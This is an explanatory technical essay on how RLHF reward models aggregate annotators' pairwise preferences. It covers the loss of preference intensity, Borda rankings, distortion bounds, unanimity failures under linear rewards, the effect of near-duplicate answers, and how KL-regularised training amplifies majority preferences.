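Siththaranjan and colleagues don't put numbers on what the grant information is worth to each group. For illustration, say that mentioning the grant costs each of the 80 high-income users one unit of utility and gives each of the 20 low-income users ten. The average change per user is

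$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

Mentioning the grant therefore raises average utility by 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the answer without the grant has a pooled reward that is higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

If the grant information were worth two units to each low-income user, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.4. If it were worth 100 units, mentioning it would raise the average by 19.2. The company would collect the same 80 and 20 records in both cases, and the fitted gap would stay at 1.39. Here the gap reflects only how many people preferred each answer, although it looks like a measure of how much better one answer is.

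### When the ranking matches average utility

Pooling doesn't always go wrong in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by average utility if hidden context affects every answer alike. Specifically, each person's deviations from the population's average utility must be independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for each. That distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which bell-shaped and uniform distributions satisfy.

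Random errors of judgment could fit this description. If annotators misjudge every answer by a random amount of similar size, the difference between the errors on two answers is symmetric around zero. The errors then favour each answer equally often, so the answer with the higher average must also win a majority of the comparisons.

The grant example breaks the condition. Relative to the average gain of 1.2, the four-fifths of users with high incomes are 2.2 units below and the one-fifth with low incomes are 8.8 above. No pair of identically distributed deviations could produce this pattern.

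The trouble can arise even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show in an example with three answers. In their example, the 10% of people who get a utility of only 1 from answer B are among those who get none from answer A.

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average chance of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
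| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, as the averages suggest. B still gets the highest reward, because 90% of people prefer it to C. B's average lead over C is less than one unit, but the size of the lead doesn't affect the count.

### Different populations with the same comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two answers and two populations. In the first population, half of the people gain 3 units from getting the second answer instead of the first, and the other half lose 1, so the second answer is better by 1 on average. In the second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the second answer is worse by 1 on average.

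If people always choose what is better for them, both populations split evenly. A method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore give both the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

An even split can also come from people who don't care. Imagine 100 people who have no preference between two answers and choose by flipping a coin. In another group of 100, half would gain ten units from the first answer rather than the second, and half would lose ten. Both groups would split about evenly, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell an indifferent population from a strongly divided one.

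The two answers have the same average utility within each group, so a developer who only wanted the higher average could choose either. But in the divided group, giving everyone the same answer leaves half the people ten units worse off than their preferred answer would. A chatbot that asked these users which answer they wanted would help them a lot, while the indifferent group would gain nothing from being asked.

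### What people's mistakes reveal

Real annotators sometimes choose the answer that is worse for them, and they probably do so more often when less is at stake. Their mistakes can therefore carry some information about intensity. To model this, researchers give each person $i$ their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)]\big)$$

Here $u_i(A)$ is the utility of answer A to that person, and $\eta$ is choice sharpness, or how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. The table applies this to the grant example.

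| Choice sharpness η | High-income users choosing the grant answer | Low-income users choosing it | All users | Pooled reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 52.6% | Mentioning the grant, by 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 50.1% | Neither, to two decimals |
| 1 | 26.9% | Almost 100% | 41.5% | Omitting it, by 0.34 |
| No mistakes | 0% | 100% | 20% | Omitting it, by 1.39 |

If people choose erratically enough, the pooled reward favours mentioning the grant, as average utility does. High-income users would have to choose against their own interests in about 38% of comparisons for this to happen. More careful annotators, whom developers prefer, make the result worse in this example, because a careful person chooses the same way whether the stake is one unit or ten.

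Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace the problem to the shape of the logistic function. Let $\Delta_u$ be the benefit to user $u$ of one answer over another, with η set to 1. The share of users who choose the first answer is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$. A reward model that had learned the average benefit would instead predict $\sigma$ of the average, and in general

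$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \neq \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]\big)$$

In the grant example, the right side is $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%, while the true share is 41.5%. Training adjusts the rewards to match the 41.5%, which moves them away from the average benefit. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero but flattens further out. Increasing a low-income user's gain from five units to ten raises their chance of choosing the grant answer only from 99.3% to 99.995%, so the extra five units barely change the data.

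Different populations can still produce identical comparisons when people make mistakes. Suppose all users have the same income and each chooses the grant answer 41.5% of the time. The company gets the same records as in the η = 1 row, but now the grant answer really is worse for the average user, by 0.34.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, whether the link between benefit and choice is the logistic function or any other continuous function. In one proof, they dilute a population with indifferent people. If 99 of every 100 users had no stake in the grant, and the stakes of the rest were 100 times larger than before, the average benefit would still be 1.2, but the records would look almost like coin flips. Diluting a population with the opposite average benefit gives nearly the same records, so a method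 that needs a fixed amount of data can't get both right.

Shirali and colleagues also show how pooled comparisons can favor a middling answer. In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length.

| Users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Last third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
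| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. With η = 1, they beat each of the other lengths just 50.3% of the time, and their fitted reward is only about 0.01 higher. If the same users chose twice as sharply, that reward gap would be about 0.36.

In a less artificial example, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). They estimated a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda rule put C first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while the average reward put D first. This is weak evidence about chatbots because the survey asked people about their own plans, not which answer they wanted from a model, and the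 researchers had to infer the rewards from how many people in each group gave each reply. They also selected the question, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Since no method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, researchers have asked how far below it a method can fall. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. The idea comes from research on voting, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to language models. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

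- Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1.
- Each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same η for everyone.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons and draws the two answers in each pair independently.
- The analysis covers one prompt at a time, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

We can put the grant example on this scale by setting one old unit equal to 0.1. The answer without the grant is then worth 0.1 to each high-income user and nothing to the others. The answer with the grant is worth 1 to each low-income user and nothing to the others. Averaged over all users, the two answers are worth 0.08 and 0.2, so a policy that always omits the grant delivers 40% as much average utility as one that always mentions it.

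How bad such a case can get depends on how unevenly choices respond to utility. A person who gains $t$ from an answer chooses it with a probability that exceeds one half by $\sigma(\eta t) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. For very small gains, this excess is close to $\eta/4$ per unit of utility. For the largest possible gain, $t = 1$, it is only $\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

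$$\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

People with tiny stakes can therefore have up to this many times more influence per unit of utility than people with the largest stakes. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this factor if each person makes only one comparison and there are many candidate answers. RLHF can't guarantee a lower distortion even when each person makes several comparisons.

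Their proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. With η = 5 and a tiny utility of 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% is enough to make every comparison split evenly. The special answer's average utility is then 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of each other answer. But because all the answers have the same comparison record, a method can pick the special one only by luck.

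Pooling can cause more distortion than this unavoidable factor. With no KL penalty, RLHF makes the policy always choose the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable factor. With three or more answers, the distortion is strictly greater than that factor, and for large η it is at least about η, roughly twice the factor.

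| Choice sharpness η | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF is guaranteed to deliver at least 85% of the best possible average utility at η = 1, but only 4% at η = 10. Gölz and colleagues consider a person who chooses the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, which corresponds to an η of about 4.60. The unavoidable factor is then about 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. Only a different method, Nash learning, is known to achieve that factor, while the upper bound for RLHF at this η is about 5.5.

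Losses can be much larger when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues use a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, but they show that the two lead to the same policies. Their worst case has three answers and works as follows at η = 10.

1. Nearly everyone gets 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. One person in 1,000 gets 1 from B and nothing from the others.
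2. C appears in the comparison data about 1,200 times as often as A or B, so almost all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C.
3. Both usually lose. But B wins about 0.10% of the time, thanks to its few supporters, and A wins about 0.06%. B therefore gets the higher reward.
4. The reference model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. The KL limit is too tight to make C common, but it allows the policy to choose freely between A and B.
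5. The policy nearly always answers B, which has an average utility of 0.001. A would have given 0.1, or 100 times as much.

Gölz and colleagues make the minority smaller and choices sharper to show that distortion under a KL limit can grow exponentially with η. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound at any value of η.

### What the worst cases leave open

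These results show how badly pooling can fail for some population, but not how badly it fails for the people who use chatbots. Gölz and colleagues choose the utilities, group sizes and comparison pairs to make the loss as large as possible. They don't estimate how often anything similar happens in real preference data, which would be hard because the comparisons don't contain the utilities.

A large ratio can also correspond to a small loss. In the example with η = 5, the best answer is 2.53 times as good as the others, but the difference between them is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost everyone's utility is close to zero whichever answer they get. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility for every answer would shrink the ratio without changing anyone's choices.

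The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers that the reference model writes. OpenAI mostly compared answers from the supervised versions of InstructGPT, and a supervised version was also its reference model, so a mismatch of 1,200 to 1 on common answers seems unlikely there. Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's distortion can still be about η when both sets of answers come from the same distribution, but they leave open how large it can get.

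Reality could also be worse than the model in some respects, because developers never have unlimited data and a reward model can't score each answer independently. The bounds are therefore best read as a reason to measure how much people care where the stakes are uneven, as with financial aid or medical advice. They aren't evidence that a typical assistant gives its users only a fraction of the benefit it could.

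### Asking richer questions

The simplest way for developers to recover some of the missing information is to collect two comparisons from each annotator and record that they came from the same person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two groups (Chidambaram et al. and Ge et al.) studied this for people whose utilities depend on known features of the answers in a simple, additive way. One comparison per person wasn't enough to tell which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should prefer, but two were enough, under mild conditions, to identify how the different types of preference are distributed in the population.

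When each person answers a question twice, the link between their two answers can distinguish populations that look the same when each person answers once. An indifferent person who flips a coin gives the same response twice only half the time, while a person with a strong preference almost always repeats it. In the grant example with η = 1, about 26% of users would choose the grant answer both times, compared with only 17% in the population of identical users who each choose it 41.5% of the time. Annotators may remember their first answer, so the second question should probably differ from the first.

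Shirali and colleagues use paired judgments to correct DPO. Their correction adds a term for the variance of the benefit across users:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

$\bar\Delta$ is the average benefit, and $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the logistic function bends at that point. Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term. A broad class of standard estimators provably can't learn the variance from anonymous data, but two judgments from the same user make an estimate possible. The approximation works best when people's stakes are fairly similar. In the grant example with η = 1, the variance is 19.4 and the formula gives an impossible probability of −16%.

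Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found this makes preferences almost completely identifiable in a model with suitable structure. This helps partly because a best-of-three choice shows which of the three answers a person ranks first, which pairwise shares can't show.

Developers may also be able to use information they already record. Halpern and colleagues mention response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. A long delay could also mean that the answers were long or the person was interrupted, so times would need careful adjustment. Some datasets contain more direct evidence. InstructGPT's rankings link several judgments by one person, and MultiPref marks preferences as clear or slight. The standard loss doesn't use these links or marks.

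None of these methods puts different people's utilities on a common scale without a further assumption. A person who always picks the better answer would make the same choices if all their utilities were ten times larger. In models that allow for mistakes, more consistent choices indicate stronger preferences, but this requires everyone to have the same η. If low-income students were more hurried than other annotators, they would make more mistakes and would therefore appear to care less about the grant.

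### Whether intensity should count

Even if a developer could measure intensity perfectly, there is an argument against using it. Suppose the model flattered an extremist movement instead of giving information about grants. If 20% of users gained ten units each from reading the flattery and 80% lost one, average utility would again rise by 1.2, so the calculation that favoured telling students about financial aid would now favour propaganda. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

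The Borda rule gives some protection against this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if people choose without mistakes, an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. Even the most passionate person can only move an answer from the bottom of their ranking to the top. This limits the influence of fanatics and students in need alike. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, but asking about intensity would make exaggeration easier, because an annotator who wants more influence would only have to claim to care more.

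Shirali and colleagues nevertheless defend average utility as the target for a single policy. Comparisons can't reveal a person's level of satisfaction, because adding a constant to all of someone's utilities changes none of their choices. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these unknown constants. Unequal weights would need a strong justification, so they choose the plain average.

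That argument rules out some attractive alternatives. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many would consider the first answer fairer. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, also ranks the first answer higher, since the products for two people are 4 and 3. But if the second person's utility were 10 higher under both answers, the products would be 24 and 33, and the ranking would reverse. A developer who wants to use such a rule must therefore decide what counts as zero for each person, and comparisons alone can't settle that. This difficulty doesn't show that the average is fair.

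Developers could instead measure intensity and limit how much it counts, as Gölz and colleagues do with a scale from 0 to 1. In the grant example, capping each person's stake at five units would still favour mentioning the grant, by 0.2 on average, while a cap of three would favour leaving it out by the same amount. These caps would give the same results for the extremist flattery, so a developer who wants to help the students without pleasing the extremists has to judge what people want as well as how strongly they want it.

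## How shared parameters and sampled answers change the result

The Borda rule ignores the intensity of people's preferences, and a real reward model won't reproduce the rule exactly. The theorem assumes that the model can give each answer any score. In practice, one set of parameters produces every score, a language model writes the candidate answers, and some topics and annotators supply far more comparisons than others.

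### One set of parameters for every answer

A common kind of reward model uses a large network to turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called features. A last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If training changes only these weights, the reward is linear:

$$r(y) = \sum_j \theta_j\, \phi_j(y)$$

Here $\phi_j(y)$ is feature $j$ of answer $y$, and $\theta_j$ is its weight. Changing one weight changes the reward of every answer that has that feature, so training can't adjust the reward of one answer alone.

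In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove that this restriction can lead to violations of unanimity, a basic requirement for voting rules. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, means that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. The Borda count always satisfies it. But for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, there is some set of answers and annotators for which the best-fitting linear reward ranks a pair of answers against everyone's preference.

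The theorem holds even if the developer has every annotator's complete ranking, compares all pairs equally often, and recruits only annotators whose own preferences follow a linear reward. So collecting more comparisons of the same answers wouldn't help. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out an incorrect value in the proof, but say that the corrected proof still establishes the theorem.

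The original proof uses six answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses only four, and the numbers below follow its design. The answers have two features, detail and brevity. Two-thirds of the annotators always prefer the more detailed answer, and the other third always prefer the briefer one.

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Borda score | Reward if scores are free | Linear reward |
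|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.05 | 0.05 | 56% | 1.14 | −0.06 |
| Y | 0.1 | −0.62 | 56% | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| Z | 5 | −5.88 | 67% | 1.51 | 0.80 |

Everyone prefers X to W, because X is slightly more detailed and slightly briefer. With free scores, X ties for second place and W comes last, but the linear reward puts X last.

The fitted weights are about −0.57 for detail and −0.62 for brevity, so the reward model penalises both qualities even though no annotator dislikes either. Two-thirds of annotators prefer Z to Y, Z to W and Y to W, so fitting these three comparisons well requires reward differences of roughly similar size. If the model rewarded only detail, Z's lead over W would be 50 times Y's lead over W. Two negative weights give much better proportions, since Z loses reward for its detail and gains slightly more for its lack of brevity. These weights rank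 X and W in the wrong order, but the two differ so little that this barely raises the loss, which is 0.72 on each comparison of X with W and would be 0.69 if they tied.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair of answers, training penalizes a large gap in reward because it contradicts some of them, and this limits how large the weights can grow. Common comparisons and comparisons between very different answers then influence the weights most. A rare or subtle distinction can have little influence even if everyone agrees about it.

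The problem arises only when there are too many answers to score independently with the available features. Two features are enough to score any three answers independently, unless they lie on a line, and 768 features are enough for up to 769 answers in general position. A large preference dataset contains far more answers than that.

### More flexible reward models

Unanimity can still fail when the linear reward is replaced with something more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, given a suitable limit on parameter size, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

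Each proof fixes the size of the reward model first and then constructs a set of answers for which unanimity fails. The construction uses four answers for a polynomial of degree 1 and 112 for one of degree 10. More flexibility therefore doesn't guarantee unanimity, but the known counterexamples become larger and more contrived. The proofs also don't cover deep networks that adjust their features during training, as many reward models do.

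Halpern and colleagues argue that this failure matters even though many annotators rarely agree perfectly, because a method that violates unanimity ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to written principles, treating each principle as a voter and comparing answers by its standard. Unanimity is common with only two or three principles, and violating it could mean giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

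Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to majority labels follows the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can express that ranking. But it can still rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. So can any rule that chooses a linear reward using only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. They propose a rule that fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

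Another option is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under certain assumptions, the linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. The fit can still contradict the majority's ranking. Ordinary preference data is far from meeting these conditions, but a developer could select or reweight comparisons to move closer to them.

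Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward disagrees with real people's preferences. They used data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. In each trial they sampled 500 groups, used a small pretrained network to convert each of the 2,000 statements into 768 features, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed the group's preference on 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs with a smaller majority.

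Some of the 22.71% may not come from shared parameters, because the Borda rule can itself contradict majorities. The 2.24% is clearer evidence of the effect of shared parameters, since a fully trained model with free scores would reverse no unanimous pairs. The researchers also fitted a linear reward by a method that directly penalises reversals, and it got only 0.44% and 1.72% wrong. So some weights on these features match almost all of the preferences, but the Bradley–Terry fit didn't find them. These figures come from the pairs used to fit the rewards, so they don't show which method would do better on new answers.

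### Near-copies of an answer

Language models often give the same few answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions of an answer in the data can depend as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the candidates as on what people want. Under the Borda rule, this number affects the result because the remaining answers are compared with each version.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. In its example, 40% of annotators prefer romance to art and art to food, 30% prefer food to romance and romance to art, and 30% prefer art to food and food to romance. If nobody makes mistakes, romance beats art by 70% to 30%, art beats food by 70% to 30%, and food beats romance by 60% to 40%.

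Now add more food answers that are nearly identical to the first, so that people split evenly when choosing between them. The Borda scores become:

| Answer | One food answer | Two food answers | Four food answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| Art | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Food | 45% | 47% | 48% |

One extra food answer moves art into first place, and with four food answers romance comes last, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The ranking shifts because each copy usually beats romance and usually loses to art. Anyone who can add candidate answers could therefore raise art's rank by writing more about food.

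Procaccia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, which wrote the descriptions and played the three types of annotator. They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The second included descriptions focused on restaurants, which served as near-copies of the food answers. A neural network trained on the first dataset gave romance the highest average reward, while one trained on the second gave art the highest, as the Borda scores predict.

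The researchers asked for descriptions with a single focus, and they acknowledge that ordinary answers about Paris would probably mix these topics. The experiment shows that near-copies can change what a neural reward model learns, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Giving near-copies less weight

To correct the problem, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight $w(y)$ and fit the rewards by minimising

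$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

$P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the rewards finite. If we treat every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together, a candidate's weight is the share of this space that is closer to it than to any other candidate.

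If romance, art and food each cover a third of the space, adding a second food answer splits food's third between the two food answers and leaves the other thirds unchanged. The weighted loss ranks answers by a weighted Borda score that also counts each answer as tied with itself. This score is 53% for romance, 50% for art and 47% for food, whether there are one, two or four food answers. More generally, the researchers prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes any reward if each annotator's own rewards change gradually with distance. In the Paris experiment, the weighted rewards stayed roughly the same when the researchers added the restaurant answers.

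The correction depends on which features the developer chooses, how they measure the distance between answers, and where they set the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose might count as very close, even though the dose could matter more than anything else in them. For the college chatbot, a measure based mainly on topic could treat a one-sentence mention of the Pell Grant as nearly the same as the full explanation, though a low-income student wouldn't see them that way. An answer far from all the others can also get a large weight, even if the language model would almost never write it.

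The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice developers often generate new answers for each comparison, so an answer may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single candidate. The measure of similarity then also determines which answers people are, in effect, voting between.

### Common topics and prolific annotators

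Shared parameters also let common topics influence the scores of answers on rare ones. Suppose a reward model has only one feature, whether an answer includes an extra paragraph of detail. Of its 1,000 comparisons, 900 concern everyday questions, and raters prefer the longer answer in 30% of these. The other 100 concern medical questions, and raters prefer the longer answer in 90% of them.

In total, 360 comparisons favour the longer answer, so the fitted weight is $\log(0.36/0.64)$, or about −0.58. The model therefore scores the shorter answer higher on medical questions too, even though nine-tenths of the medical comparisons favour the longer one. If half of all the comparisons had been medical, the weight would have been about +0.41, and the model would have preferred longer answers on every subject.

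A real reward model also receives the prompt, so it can learn that medical questions are different. How well it learns this depends on its features and on how many medical comparisons it sees. For InstructGPT, OpenAI adjusted the loss so that long rankings didn't count for much more than short ones. This made the weights of individual prompts more equal, but a topic with ten times as many prompts still contributed about ten times as much to the loss.

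The number of comparisons per person matters in the same way. Suppose that in the college chatbot example, each of the 20 low-income users makes five comparisons, while each of the 80 high-income users still makes one. There are now 100 records favouring the answer with the grant and 80 against it, so the pooled reward favours mentioning the grant by 0.22. This helps the low-income students, but the cause is their extra comparisons, not their number or their need for the money. In Anthropic's early data, about 20 people supplied 80% of the comparisons, an average of 4% each.

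A developer who records annotators' identities can give each person the same total weight. But then someone who made three comparisons counts as much as someone who made 3,000, and a single careless choice can have a large effect. *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for calibrating reward models to individual annotators, uses partial pooling, a standard statistical technique that combines an estimate from each person's own data with the group average. Estimates for people with little data usually end up closer to the average.

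### Which answers the features can tell apart

So far, the features have mostly been a limitation, and richer ones seem like an improvement. Dong and colleagues argue that they also reveal more of the disagreement among annotators, which a single score can't represent. They divide a reward model's avoidable-looking error into two parts:

$$L(r) - L^{*} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

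$L^{*}$ is the loss from predicting the true share of votes $p$ for every pair. $\tilde p$ is the average share across pairs the reward model cannot distinguish, and $\hat p$ is the share its scores predict. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as a majority cycle.

In the earlier cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Features that separate all three answers lead to a three-way tie, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. Now suppose that A and C have identical features. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so it splits the vote evenly against the two combined. Because the reward model can't tell A and C apart, there is no longer a cycle for it to fit, and the agreement cost falls to zero. The excess loss is still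 about 0.057, now all embedding loss, so separating A from C doesn't improve the fit.

Dong and colleagues tested two small pretrained text encoders on joke ratings, sushi rankings, human judgments of chatbot conversations, and synthetic data. As they used more features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They found the same pattern with DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid it.

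The rise in one part of the error is better established than a rise in the total. If a larger set of features keeps every distinction in the smaller set, a freely trained scoring layer can ignore the added distinctions, so the best possible fit to the same comparisons can't get worse. Any increase in the total must come from something else, such as imperfect training or a limit on the scores. The result is therefore not a good reason to prefer cruder reward models.

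Choosing a reward model's features is partly choosing how to combine preferences. Features that merge near-copies of an answer can reduce the copies' influence, but they can also hide a distinction that some annotators care about. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so even before annotators compare any answers, pretraining has helped determine which distinctions the reward model can make.

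### Evidence from widely used reward models

The closest evidence about widely used reward models concerns superficial features such as length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers exaggerated one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and then compared preference models' choices with people's. They traced the models' biases to training data for widely used reward models, in which such features were unevenly distributed between the preferred and rejected answers.

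This fits the idea that a reward model can turn a common pattern into a general rule and apply it where people wouldn't. But the tests weren't designed to separate the effect of shared parameters from other causes. As a remedy, the researchers added comparisons in which the exaggerated answer loses, so they too changed the data rather than the loss function.

None of these works measured how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference, or how much near-copies and prolific annotators change its ranking. The failure of unanimity has been proved, and measured on a small linear model. The effect of near-copies has been proved and simulated. The extra weight of prolific annotators follows directly from the loss, but its effect on a large model's scores is unknown. As a first test, researchers could train a large reward model on the individual votes in a dataset such as MultiPref,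 count how many unanimous pairs it reverses, and then train it again with every annotator weighted equally.

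## How training against the reward enlarges majorities

A reward model can correctly predict every split among annotators, and training against it can still produce a policy that rarely gives the answers the minority prefers. In the college chatbot example, 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the grant, and the fitted reward gap of 1.39 corresponds to that share. With that gap, how often the trained policy mentions the grant depends on the KL coefficient β and on how often the reference model mentioned it, so the rate need not be 20%.

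### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so both terms in the brackets fit into one logarithm. Let $\pi^{*}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is then

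$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$. This proves the formula that DPO is based on.

When the formula compares two answers, $Z$ cancels. If a share $p$ of comparisons favours answer A over answer B and the reward model fits that share exactly, then

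$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the annotators' odds, after raising the annotators' odds to the power 1/β.

### A 20% minority after training

An 80/20 split against mentioning the grant is odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy's odds against mentioning it are 4 to 1 at β = 1, 16 to 1 at β = 0.5, and about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the policy mentions the grant for this and other reference models.

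| Grant answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 1 in 1 million |
| 50%, with three-person majority labels | 10.4% | 1.3% | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 90% | 69% | 36% | 1 in 117,000 |
| 99% | 96% | 86% | 1 in 10,600 |

The policy reproduces the 80/20 split only when the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1. If the reference model already matches the population, training in effect counts the majority twice and cuts the minority's share from 20% to 5.9%, even at β = 1. A reference model that strongly favours the grant answer can protect it, but not when β is small.

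The penalty does so little at β = 0.1 because moving all the probability to one of two likely answers produces only a small KL divergence. If the reference model is evenly split, a policy that always omits the grant gains 0.69 in average reward. Its KL divergence is also 0.69, but the objective multiplies that by β, so the penalty cancels only a tenth of the gain.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Its example is a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards were the logarithms of these shares and the reference model gave the four answers equal probability, the policy would recommend a higher minimum wage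 81% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

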